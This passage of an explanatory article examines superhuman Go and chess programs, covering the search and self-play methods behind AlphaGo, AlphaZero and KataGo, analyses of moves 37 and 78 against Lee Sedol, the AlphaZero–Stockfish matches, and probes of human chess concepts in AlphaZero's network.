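# What superhuman game-playing AI shows about understanding systems that outperform us

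## Go, chess and the programs that surpassed human players

Go and chess are two-player board games in which both players see the whole board and nothing depends on luck. People have studied both for centuries, and for most of that time the best players were human. That changed for chess in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, and for Go in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Programs for both games have since become much stronger. The best are superhuman, meaning they are stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. The word does not mean that they never make errors or cannot be beaten.

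Go and chess interest people who worry about more general AI because they provide years of evidence on how humans fare against a system that is better than they are, at a task where the rules determine who won. Researchers have measured whether people can follow what such a system does, learn from it, or find its mistakes and use them to win. It is harder to know how far the results apply to an AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything, and that depends partly on how the games and the programs work.

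### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone of their colour on an empty intersection, or point, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black goes first. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them.

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes all of its stones off the board. A lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones. A group of forty stones with only one liberty left can be captured in one move.

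An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. If White has surrounded a black group that has only one eye, White can play inside the eye, fill the last liberty and capture the whole group. White can't do this to a group with two separate eyes, because a white stone in either eye would have no liberties while the black group would still have the other eye, and most rule sets forbid such a suicidal move. A group with two eyes is permanently alive. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, unless it can first capture some of the stones around it. Much of the skill in Go lies in judging, many moves ahead, which groups will live.

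Without the ko rule, some captures could repeat for ever. Black would take a single stone, White would take one straight back, and the board would look as it did before. The rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier position, so White has to play elsewhere first. White will normally choose a move that threatens something large, and if Black answers the threat, White may retake. A fight over one stone can therefore depend on what is happening at the far side of the board.

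The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under Chinese rules, each player counts the points their stones occupy plus their territory, the empty points that only their stones surround. White gets extra points for moving second, typically 7.5, and the higher total wins. Japanese and Korean players count differently but nearly always get the same winner. Before counting, human players agree which stranded stones are dead and remove them. Programs usually train under the stricter Tromp-Taylor rules, which omit this step, so any stone that hasn't been captured still counts. A weaker player can take a handicap of extra stones placed on the board before play begins.

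For chess, the reader only needs to know the moves and that strong players often draw. A stronger player can take a handicap by starting with a piece missing, which players call giving odds.

### How a program chooses a move

Older chess programs combined human knowledge with fast calculation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the design that Deep Blue and its successors shared. The program looks ahead through a tree of possible continuations. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches with a formula that grandmasters helped to write, which covers factors such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option, and skips any branch that it can prove irrelevant. Skipping branches in this way is called alpha-beta pruning,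 so the method is usually called alpha-beta search.

The same approach failed in Go, partly because Go has far more possible positions than chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts the number for chess at around 10⁴⁷, while *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's own account of its program, gives 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. It also failed because nobody could write a good formula for judging a Go position. The programs that eventually succeeded learned to judge positions with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training.

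AlphaGo had two neural networks. Given a position, its policy network gives each legal move a probability of being chosen, and its value network estimates who will win. Later programs merge the two into one network with two outputs, but the policy output still proposes moves and the value output still evaluates the resulting positions.

Tree search puts the proposals and judgements together. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, set the procedure out in full. Each step of the search starts from the current position and walks down the tree of continuations examined so far. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest value of

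Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where

- s is the position and a is a legal move in it;
- N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, that is, how many times the search has already gone through it, and N(s) is the total over all the moves available in s;
- Q(s,a) is the average of the value estimates from all the positions that the search has reached through that move;
- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move;
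- c is a constant that sets how much weight the second term has. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses 1.1 for KataGo, a public Go program.

When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, and the network gives move probabilities and a value for it. The program then goes back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating the move's average value with the new result. After hundreds or thousands of these walks, it plays the move with the most visits.

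The first term of the rule favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy network but few visits so far. Suppose the search has made 100 visits from some position, including 80 to an obvious move with P = 0.5 and an average value of 0.55, and 3 to an odd-looking move with P = 0.05 and an average value of 0.50. With c at 1.1, the obvious move scores 0.55 + 0.07 = 0.62 and the odd one 0.50 + 0.14 = 0.64, so the odd move gets the next visit despite its lower average. If that visit finds nothing new, the odd move's bonus shrinks and the search returns to the obvious move. If it finds a strong continuation, the odd move's average rises and it gets more visits.

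In the same position, a move to which the policy network gives one chance in 10,000 would start with a bonus of about 0.001, and the search could leave it unexplored for a very long time. Searching ahead corrects many of the network's misjudgements, but the network determines which moves the search tries first. The program also uses the same rule and the same network to choose the opponent's replies, so in effect it prepares for an opponent that plays as it does.

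Changing the number of visits per move is a convenient way to adjust a program's strength. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero's network playing its first choice with no search had an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program. (A 200-point lead in Elo means roughly a 75% chance of winning.) Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. They are less definite about KataGo with no search, which they describe in one passage as near the level of a top-100 European player and in another as competitive with top professionals.

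### How self-play trains the networks

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's networks on thousands of expert human games, then had the program play against versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It was given only the rules and started with random weights, so its first moves were random.

Its training runs in a loop. The program plays games against itself, using tree search for both sides. For every position it records the share of visits that each move received, and when the game is over it adds who won. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that its outputs come closer to these records, and the adjusted network guides the search in the next round of games. In symbols, training reduces the quantity

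(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme weights. Here z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the result that the network predicted. The second term compares π(a), the probability that the search gave each move, with p(a), the probability that the policy network gave it. It is smallest when the two agree.

The loop improves play because the search looks ahead and usually picks better moves than the policy network does on its own. The network therefore learns from a somewhat stronger player, itself combined with search, and when it improves, so does the search. The rules of the game, rather than the network's own estimates, determine who wins, so the results provide an independent check on the training. To keep the games varied, the program adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search.

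AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, using 1,600 search steps to choose each move. After three hours it chased captures like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games showed a basic grasp of life and death and of territory. It learned some things in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training.

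Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find and remove the weaknesses that are easy to discover. But it may leave weaknesses in positions that the program's own games rarely or never reach, and an opponent could exploit them.

### From Deep Blue to the programs of 2026

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, whom it beat 5–0 in October 2015. The following March, it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, and its move 37 in the second game was so unusual that commentators still discuss it. In January 2017 a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. All of these versions first learned from human games.

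AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. After 72 hours of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee, and a larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to imitate human games. This network predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. The researchers took this as a sign that the self-taught program may have been playing a qualitatively different kind of Go.

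In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separately trained network for each. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, then a leading alpha-beta program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

DeepMind did not release these programs, so others rebuilt them publicly. Volunteers began training Leela Zero, for Go, in 2017 and Leela Chess Zero in 2018 by pooling their own computers. Wu's KataGo appeared in 2019. By his account, it passed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's superhuman reconstruction, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation ELF OpenGo had used. This made superhuman Go programs accessible to ordinary researchers and is the main reason so many experiments on Go use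 KataGo.

Stockfish kept its fast search but replaced the handwritten formula with a small neural network. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, the newest version, the developers train that network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network has rescored, so the two traditions have partly merged. The previous version, Stockfish 18, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, according to its release notes.

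Stockfish is also the leading chess program in 2026. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it beat Reckless, a newcomer, 59–41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ran from January to April. Leela Chess Zero, which lost the final in 11 of Stockfish's 18 earlier titles, remains close. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added over 100 Elo points to Leela's strength and brought it tournament victories over Stockfish.

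The ranking in Go is less certain. Wang and colleagues called KataGo the strongest publicly available program in 2023, and in May 2024 KataGo's training site announced a larger network that was by far the strongest yet for a given number of search visits. Some rivals, including Golaxy and FineArt, are not publicly available, and *Adversarial policies in Go* counts these two as superhuman as well.

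### Following, learning and exploiting

People can hope to do three things with a program that plays better than they do, and each needs its own test.

Following a program means predicting its moves or explaining them. Prediction is easy to score by showing people positions, asking which move comes next, and counting how often they are right. Monroe and colleagues use the same measure to test how well programs predict people, and their best model names the human move 57.1% of the time. Explanations are harder to check, because a plausible story can fit almost any move after the fact. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) propose that the idea in a good explanation should also work in positions the explainer has not seen, distinguishing those where the advantage survives from those where it is gone.

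A player has learned from a program if they play better afterwards without its help. The test is to compare the same people, or the same population of players, before and after they had access to the program. But players can memorise a program's opening moves, which improves their play while the game stays in familiar positions and may not improve it beyond them.

Exploiting a program means winning through its errors, but a win alone does not prove this, because a stronger player would win too. Wang and colleagues therefore look for non-transitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. They also measure the computing power an attack needs, since anyone could in principle beat KataGo by training a stronger version of it for longer. The programs they trained to attack KataGo passed both tests, beating it at superhuman settings but losing to human amateurs,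 and using less than 14% of its training computation.

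## Move 37 and move 78 in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo easily. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective from 2026, he had reviewed the program's wins against Fan Hui in October 2015 and judged it about as strong as a top amateur. In the five months between those games and the match in Seoul, DeepMind trained the program further, and Fan advised its developers. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) admits that he took the match for a casual experiment and underestimated how powerful AI could be.

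AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March 2016. It played Black in the second game the next day, so it made the odd-numbered moves and Lee made the even-numbered ones. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, sat opposite Lee and played AlphaGo's moves on the board.

### Game 2 and the shoulder hit

AlphaGo broke with convention well before move 37. Kierulf (2016) picks out two earlier moves in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post from the day of the game. At move 13, the program built a position at the top of the board, although professionals would first have extended at the bottom. Move 15 was a peep (a threat to cut enemy stones apart), which players normally save for much later.

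Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the right-hand side of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally from an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The player who makes it gains strength in the centre and lets the opponent take the territory underneath. Go players count lines from the edge, and they generally use stones on the third line to enclose territory and stones on the fourth to build influence towards the centre. A shoulder hit against a third-line stone gives the opponent territory only two points deep. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth, and so offered Lee a strip three points deep.

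Move 37 broke a rule that Go players learn from a very young age. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalls that they are taught to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. He also recalls that the move so shocked players that they suspected the operator of misplacing the stone. Google Arts & Culture recounts that one of the match commentators checked his screens for a mistake, while suggesting that the move might be original. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) adds that the commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play it.

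The people who built AlphaGo understood how it chose moves in general, but they could not explain why it had chosen this one either. Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues in the company's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that DeepMind's in-house commentator, Lucas Baker, was taken aback and briefly stopped talking. The group in the office then spent an hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

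Dean reports that Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, while others put it at 15. Lee went on to lose. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, he said at the press conference that he was speechless and had never felt he was leading. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, admitted there that his team had not been very confident towards the end because the professional commentators kept changing their minds.

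### What "one in ten thousand" measured

After the game, DeepMind's engineers looked up AlphaGo's estimate of the probability that a human would play move 37 and found that it was about one in ten thousand. Fan Hui explains for Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo's calculations gave a one in ten thousand chance of a player selecting the move, and Dean likewise describes the figure as the chance that a human would have played it. The number is easily misread as AlphaGo's confidence in the move or as the chance that AlphaGo would find it. Google DeepMind's page on AlphaGo leaves room for both misreadings because it gives only the chance of the move "being used" and does not specify by whom.

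The number has this meaning because DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts, adjusting it until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. For each legal move, the network therefore estimated how likely an expert was to play there. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so someone choosing a point at random would have picked move 37 about once in 325 attempts. The network's estimate for an expert was about thirty times lower.

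The probability was only the network's forecast. Nobody had counted how often professionals play such a move in such a position, and a network that predicts the wrong move 43% of the time may not be accurate about very rare events. The commentators' reaction at least suggests that a low probability was correct.

AlphaGo assessed whether the move was good separately, using its value estimates and its search. According to the British Go Association's report, AlphaGo rated the move as good but as one that a human would never play. Later programs such as AlphaGo Zero and KataGo train their policy networks to predict the choices of their own search. A low probability in those programs therefore means that the search seldom ends up choosing the move, and it doesn't indicate how likely a human is to play it.

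### How the search could still choose it

A program that only imitated experts would almost never play a move with a probability of one in ten thousand. AlphaGo could because its search selects moves by their average value plus a bonus, c · P · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)), and the probability P affects only the bonus. A neglected move's bonus grows as the search visits the position more often.

To illustrate the effect with made-up numbers, suppose that c is 5 and the search has already made 100,000 visits from the current position.

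- An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 316 / 1, or about 0.16.
- A favourite with a probability of 0.3 that has received 50,000 of the visits has a bonus of 5 × 0.3 × 316 / 50,001, or about 0.01.

The favourite has had so many visits that its high probability hardly affects the program's choice any more. An untried move has no average yet, so the program has to assume a starting value for it. If that value is no more than about 0.15 below the favourite's average, the program visits the unlikely move next.

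Once the search has tried the unlikely move, the evaluation determines whether it keeps visiting that move. Suppose the favourite has an average of 0.50 and a total of 0.51. If the unlikely move is worth 0.45, its total drops to 0.53 after one visit and to 0.50 after two, and the search returns to the favourite. If it is worth 0.55, its average alone exceeds the favourite's total, and the search keeps visiting it for as long as deeper search confirms that value. Since the program plays the move with the most visits, the unlikely move must still overtake the favourite's 50,000 visits to be played.

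Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome its very low probability. The 2016 version of AlphaGo calculated values from a value network and from quick playouts, in which a simpler network trained on human moves played the game out to the end. Bailey infers that the high value came from the value network, since only that network had learned from self-play. This is plausible but not certain, because human-like playouts can also end well after a move that humans would not have chosen.

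Bailey also concludes that the move was not inevitable. Training involved much chance, and a second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have learned to value such positions. Even the AlphaGo that played in Seoul relied on randomness in its playouts, and Bailey found no guarantee in DeepMind's paper that the search would try every legal move.

Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but move 37 convinced him that it was creative. Yet AlphaGo had found the move by calculating, and Dean quotes one of DeepMind's engineers calling the program "a very, very simple program". Hassabis's definition of creativity, which he gives for Google Arts & Culture, doesn't depend on how a move is found. He says a creative move must be effective as well as original, because anyone can play an original move by playing at random. The commentators' surprise is good evidence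 that move 37 was original, but its effectiveness has to be judged by what it did in the game.

### How good the move was

DeepMind's leaders have long credited move 37 with winning game 2. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls it decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Silver's account is similar. Kierulf gave a more local explanation on the day: move 37, a shoulder hit, made AlphaGo's odd peep at move 15 and a follow-up at move 29 work together, and Black even ended up with 10 points of territory there.

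Other strong players, as reported, gave move 37 no part in the result. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a running report on the match, quotes the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk, who thought that Lee had played safe, reached the endgame and then lost through mistakes in overtime. A poster in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* relayed the opinion of another professional, Myungwan Kim, who around move 150 could find almost no mistakes by Lee. Both could be right, because Kim was judging the game only up to that point and Yoo was explaining how it ended.

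Modern programs can help assess move 37, since they are much stronger than either the commentators or the AlphaGo of 2016. The most direct comparison of the move with its alternatives is AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), which ran the game through KataGo. KataGo would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. Players who have since looked at the position with newer KataGo networks report informally that the policy network alone, with no search, gives the move a probability of around 25%. They also report that the estimate of who is winning barely changes over move 37 and the next few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both sides had other options about as good. The 25% measures something different from AlphaGo's figure of one in ten thousand, because KataGo's network predicts what its own search will prefer, while AlphaGo's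 figure was a prediction of human play.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, a study mainly about how professional play has changed, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo, at 500 visits per position, to estimate the winning chances throughout the game. AlphaGo, playing Black, began with a winning chance of about 40% because White received 7.5 extra points. The largest single jump in Black's favour came at ply 50 (a ply is one move by one player), and AlphaGo stayed decisively ahead from then on. By ply 75 the estimate had levelled off close to a certain win. This counts against Yoo's explanation, because by KataGo's estimate the game was all but decided long before the endgame.

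The lack of a comparable jump at move 37 would be expected if the move was good and KataGo already rated it highly. A strong program's estimate of a position already accounts for a good move by the player whose turn it is, so playing one changes the estimate little. Large jumps mostly come from an opponent's mistake, or occasionally from a move that the program had underrated. If Cerioli and colleagues number plies as Go players number moves, ply 50 was Lee's, and the jump there probably reflects a mistake he made.

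KataGo's estimate is harder to reconcile with the claim that move 37 was decisive. If KataGo is right, the game was still open after the move, and Lee's position became losing about a dozen moves later. Hassabis remarked that the stone was in the right place a hundred moves on, but by then the result would have been largely settled. The move may still have unsettled Lee or created a position in which a human was likely to go wrong. KataGo's estimate cannot rule this out, because it assumes strong replies from both sides and does not measure how hard a position is for a person. Still, the evidence from the board suggests that move 37 was a good move and one of several reasonable choices.

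### Whether players came to understand it

Some Go players regard the explanations of move 37 as guesswork. The experts who gave them had at first suspected a mistake by the operator, and they accepted the move as it became clear that AlphaGo was winning. If people find reasons for a move only after they know the result, they could have done the same for many other moves, and a stronger program may show those reasons to be wrong. Lanctot said that he and his colleagues were "rationalizing" as they watched the rest of the game.

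Move 37 is harder to explain than a move that starts a sharp fight, which has a definite outcome that a player can work out and show to others. Choosing move 37 meant preferring the kinds of position it would lead to during the next fifty or a hundred moves. Any explanation of that preference in words may be little better than a plausible story.

The reply to this is that a strong player can see the likely continuations without a computer, because the move involves no deep, hidden tactics. In 2016, professionals lacked the judgement that those continuations were good for Black. People can acquire such judgement through practice and feedback, as they acquired their old judgement about third and fourth lines, and they may use it well without being able to put it into words. Silver claims that this has happened, and that players now find the move reasonable and count it as part of Go knowledge.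 Fan, whose 5–0 defeat had made him fear for the future of the game, believes more broadly that AlphaGo played well because tradition did not restrict it, and that its example has freed human players to think differently.

Kierulf and Hassabis both worked with DeepMind on AlphaGo, and neither offers a test of his explanation. A researcher could design one along the lines that Press and Golubev propose for explanations in general. The researcher would show professionals new positions, some where a fifth-line shoulder hit works and some similar ones where it fails, and see whether they can tell where it works. Without results from such a test, the case for the move is much stronger than the case for any particular explanation of it. KataGo, which learned through self-play, arrived at the same shoulder hit. That is good evidence that the move was sound, but it does not confirm either man's reasons.

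### Game 4 and move 78

Lee also lost the third game, and with it the match. He had been trying to find a weakness in AlphaGo. Michael Redmond, the American professional who commentated in English, thought Lee had arguably abandoned his natural style in the first two games to look for one. Asked after game 2 what AlphaGo's weaknesses were, Lee replied that he obviously hadn't found them.

Lee played White in game 4, on 13 March. According to Google's match report, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Then he played move 78, a wedge between black stones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79 and resigned after 180 moves. Redmond called move 78 brilliant and credited it with the win, and players later named it "God's Touch".

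Hassabis wrote on Twitter that day that AlphaGo's value network still put its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the figure fell sharply only around move 87. For about eight moves, then, AlphaGo chose moves using an estimate that was badly wrong. During the moves that mattered most, the estimate would have misled anyone who relied on it to know how the game was going.

Google DeepMind gives move 78 the same probability as move 37, one in ten thousand, but here the low estimate hurt the program. AlphaGo's search used the policy network to propose Lee's replies as well as its own moves, so it rarely visited a reply with such a low probability, and the positions that followed had little influence on its plans. AlphaGo was more likely to find an unlikely move of its own than to foresee one by Lee, because the bonus grows with the number of visits to the position in which the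 move is available. In the illustrative figures above, the current position had 100,000 visits, so a one-in-ten-thousand move got a bonus of 0.16. In a position several moves ahead, which might have had only 100 visits, a move with the same probability would get a bonus of 0.005.

This explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for move 78, but not why it chose the wrong reply at move 79. By then Lee's stone was on the board, so every line of the search began from a position that contained it, and the move's low probability no longer mattered. AlphaGo also kept overestimating its chances for several more moves. Either the value network misjudged the resulting positions, or the policy network also gave low probabilities to the moves that mattered next, so the search did not reach them in time. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is not enough to tell which happened, and both may have contributed.

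Lee won game 4 after losing the first three, but one win in five is weak evidence that he had worked out how to exploit AlphaGo, since a very strong player will sometimes beat a slightly stronger one in ordinary play. The Korean commentator Song Taegon thought Lee had worked it out, at least in part. He suggested after game 4 that Lee could now read AlphaGo better, and he predicted a much closer final game. Game 5 was close until the end, but AlphaGo won it after 280 moves. People found repeatable ways to beat superhuman Go programs only years later, with the help of other programs trained for the purpose.

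In game 5, observers still had trouble judging AlphaGo's moves, even after watching the first four games. Move 48 looked to Redmond like a mistake similar to the one AlphaGo had made in game 4, but Google's report on the game said the move might instead have been "a creative and effective new move".

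## AlphaZero's chess and the human concepts found inside its network

AlphaZero played well over a thousand games of chess against Stockfish, while the match in Seoul gave observers only five games to study. Because AlphaZero had taught itself chess, researchers later searched its network for ideas that human players would recognise.

### The two matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero's unbeaten result in its first match against Stockfish, which Silver and colleagues announced in December 2017, drew immediate objections. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, raised several in a statement that Doggers reproduced in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish contains code that identifies critical moments and spends extra time on them, but this was useless in the match because every move got exactly one minute. The version used was a year old, and it ran with far more parallel search threads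 than anyone had properly tested and too little memory for its hash table, which stores the results of earlier analysis. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

Others had similar complaints. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quotes a researcher, Collados, who pointed out that most competitions give each side a fixed amount of time for the whole game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero had used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on the equivalent of his laptop. The supercomputer description fits AlphaZero's training, which used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, but AlphaZero played the match on four.

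A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported a longer match under conditions much closer to those of a computer chess championship.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | One minute per move | Three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
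| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

AlphaZero also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a version with an opening book, a library of prepared opening moves. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White, though not enough to win the match. Silver and colleagues attributed some of AlphaZero's extra losses to the random variation they had added to its opening moves so that games would not repeat.

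Romstad was right that the first match exaggerated the gap. If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to about 57%, cutting its Elo advantage from roughly 100 points to 50. Draws rose from 72% to 84% of games, although longer thinking time tends to produce more draws between strong programs anyway. But AlphaZero still won clearly, so the poor conditions cannot explain all of its first victory.

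The objection about hardware is harder to settle, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and there is no agreed way to compare them with ordinary processors. In the most relevant match, AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. DeepMind ran all of these matches itself, and nobody else could test AlphaZero.

### How AlphaZero played

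The fullest description of AlphaZero's style is in *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the Women's International Master Natasha Regan. DeepMind gave them access to unpublished games for the book, and they investigated more than two thousand, according to Simon & Schuster's page on it. They worked closely with AlphaZero's developers and admired the program, so they were not neutral judges. But DeepMind published 210 of the chess games, so other players can check many of their claims.

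Three of the habits they identify concern how AlphaZero attacked. A player usually castles early, which moves the king towards a corner behind a row of pawns. AlphaZero often advanced its rook's pawn, the one on the edge of the board, right up to those pawns. It gave up pawns and pieces for an advantage that might take dozens of moves to show. It also restricted the movement of enemy pieces, sometimes until they were almost useless.

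A game from the 2017 match, which Sadler and Regan call "Risky rooks", has all three. AlphaZero, playing White, had given up a pawn in the opening and pushed its rook's pawn to within two squares of the far edge, next to the pawns around Stockfish's king. At move 45, Stockfish withdrew its queen into the corner beside the king. AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight. Players conventionally value a queen at nine pawns, a rook at five, and a bishop or knight at three. By that count, Stockfish was now ahead by the equivalent of four pawns.

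AlphaZero next placed its remaining rook on the diagonal leading out of the corner, with its own queen protecting it. Stockfish's queen could now move to only two squares. The advanced pawn could capture it on one, and on the other it would take the rook but be captured in return. Stockfish's king could not move. Stockfish was in effect playing without its strongest piece, so its lead by the conventional count was misleading. It eventually gave up the queen for the rook and lost after 60 moves.

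Sadler reports that his own chess programs still chose the queen's retreat into the corner after six hours or more of analysis, so the limit of one minute per move doesn't explain it.

Sadler and Regan suggest that the two programs' designs explain much of the difference in style. Stockfish then used a handwritten formula that added up a separate score for each factor, so a trapped queen kept nearly its full value. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, told them that conventional programs had to give mobility a small weight because they applied that weight with little regard to the position. In AlphaZero's network, a piece's value could depend on everything else on the board. AlphaZero may also have favored positions with many promising options because it averaged over continuations, whereas Stockfish relied on the single best one. These explanations fit the games, but Sadler and Regan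 inferred them from the programs' designs and play, without examining what the network computed.

Sadler could often explain AlphaZero's moves better than he could predict them. In a game called "Endgame class", AlphaZero gave away a pawn that Sadler considered one of its strongest assets. He had expected a different plan, and the move completely surprised him. Afterwards he could describe what AlphaZero had gained, including open lines for its rooks and an enemy king shut in the corner.

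The ideas also had some precedent in human chess. Sadler and Regan compare "Risky rooks" with a game that Judit Polgar won in 2000 by confining her opponent's king and rook. Garry Kasparov, quoted by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) in *AlphaZero*, found the program's dynamic style "much like my own". However, authors who want to teach readers tend to choose games they can explain, so the book cannot show what share of AlphaZero's play makes sense to experts.

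### Reading human concepts from the network

David Silver told Sadler and Regan that AlphaZero's network could in principle learn familiar chess features, or complex ones that are useful to the machine but hard for people to interpret. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) investigated which kind it had learned. Researchers had already found human concepts in other networks, but those networks had learned from material that people had produced or labelled. AlphaZero was a stricter test because it had never seen a human game.

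The network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations and passes them to the next. A probe is a simple formula that tries to calculate a human concept from the activations of one layer:

g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations, and the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that g comes as close as possible to the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, they convert g into a probability.

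In this study, a concept is anything a programmer can calculate from the position. McGrath and colleagues took some concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation formula, including mobility and king safety, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. They typically fitted each probe to about 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. A probe scores 1 if it is always exactly right and 0 if it does no better than giving the average value every time or, for a yes-or-no concept, guessing.

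The researchers kept the probes simple because a more powerful probe might compute king safety directly from the piece positions, and its success would then reveal little about the network. For the same reason, they penalised probes that used many activations.

They also ran three controls:

- They applied probes to the raw description of the board, to see how much of a concept was readable before the network did anything.
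- They applied probes to the network before training, when its weights were still random.
- They replaced the concept with random values, which no probe should be able to predict. In the version that McGrath and colleagues published in 2022, this control scored zero everywhere.

If a probe does much better on the trained network than on the raw board or the untrained network, training must have made the concept easier to read. Training can put information about the position into a form that a simple formula can use, much as decrypting an image makes it readable. It cannot add information about the position, because everything about the position already follows from the board.

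Many concepts passed this test. Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, but from 64,000 training steps onwards the probe scored above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and their accuracy rose from layer to layer. This suggests that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead, before the tree search begins.

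Many of the concepts began to be readable around step 32,000 of a million training steps. A second training run produced much the same pattern. Some concepts, mostly involving pawns, were exceptions, and a few scored close to zero throughout. Those failures may come from the penalty on using many activations, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

McGrath and colleagues then used the concepts in a formula to predict the network's estimate of who would win. When the formula included only the number of pieces of each type, its weights settled near the conventional piece values after about 128,000 training steps. When it included broader concepts, material began to affect the prediction at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000.

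Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, examined random samples of 100 games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the measurements. He judged that the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it understood the value of material better. By 64,000 steps the main improvement was in king safety, and by 128,000 the program was better at telling which attacks would succeed. His account agrees well with the measured order, which suggests that the concepts were related to how AlphaZero played.

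### AlphaZero's openings and five centuries of human play

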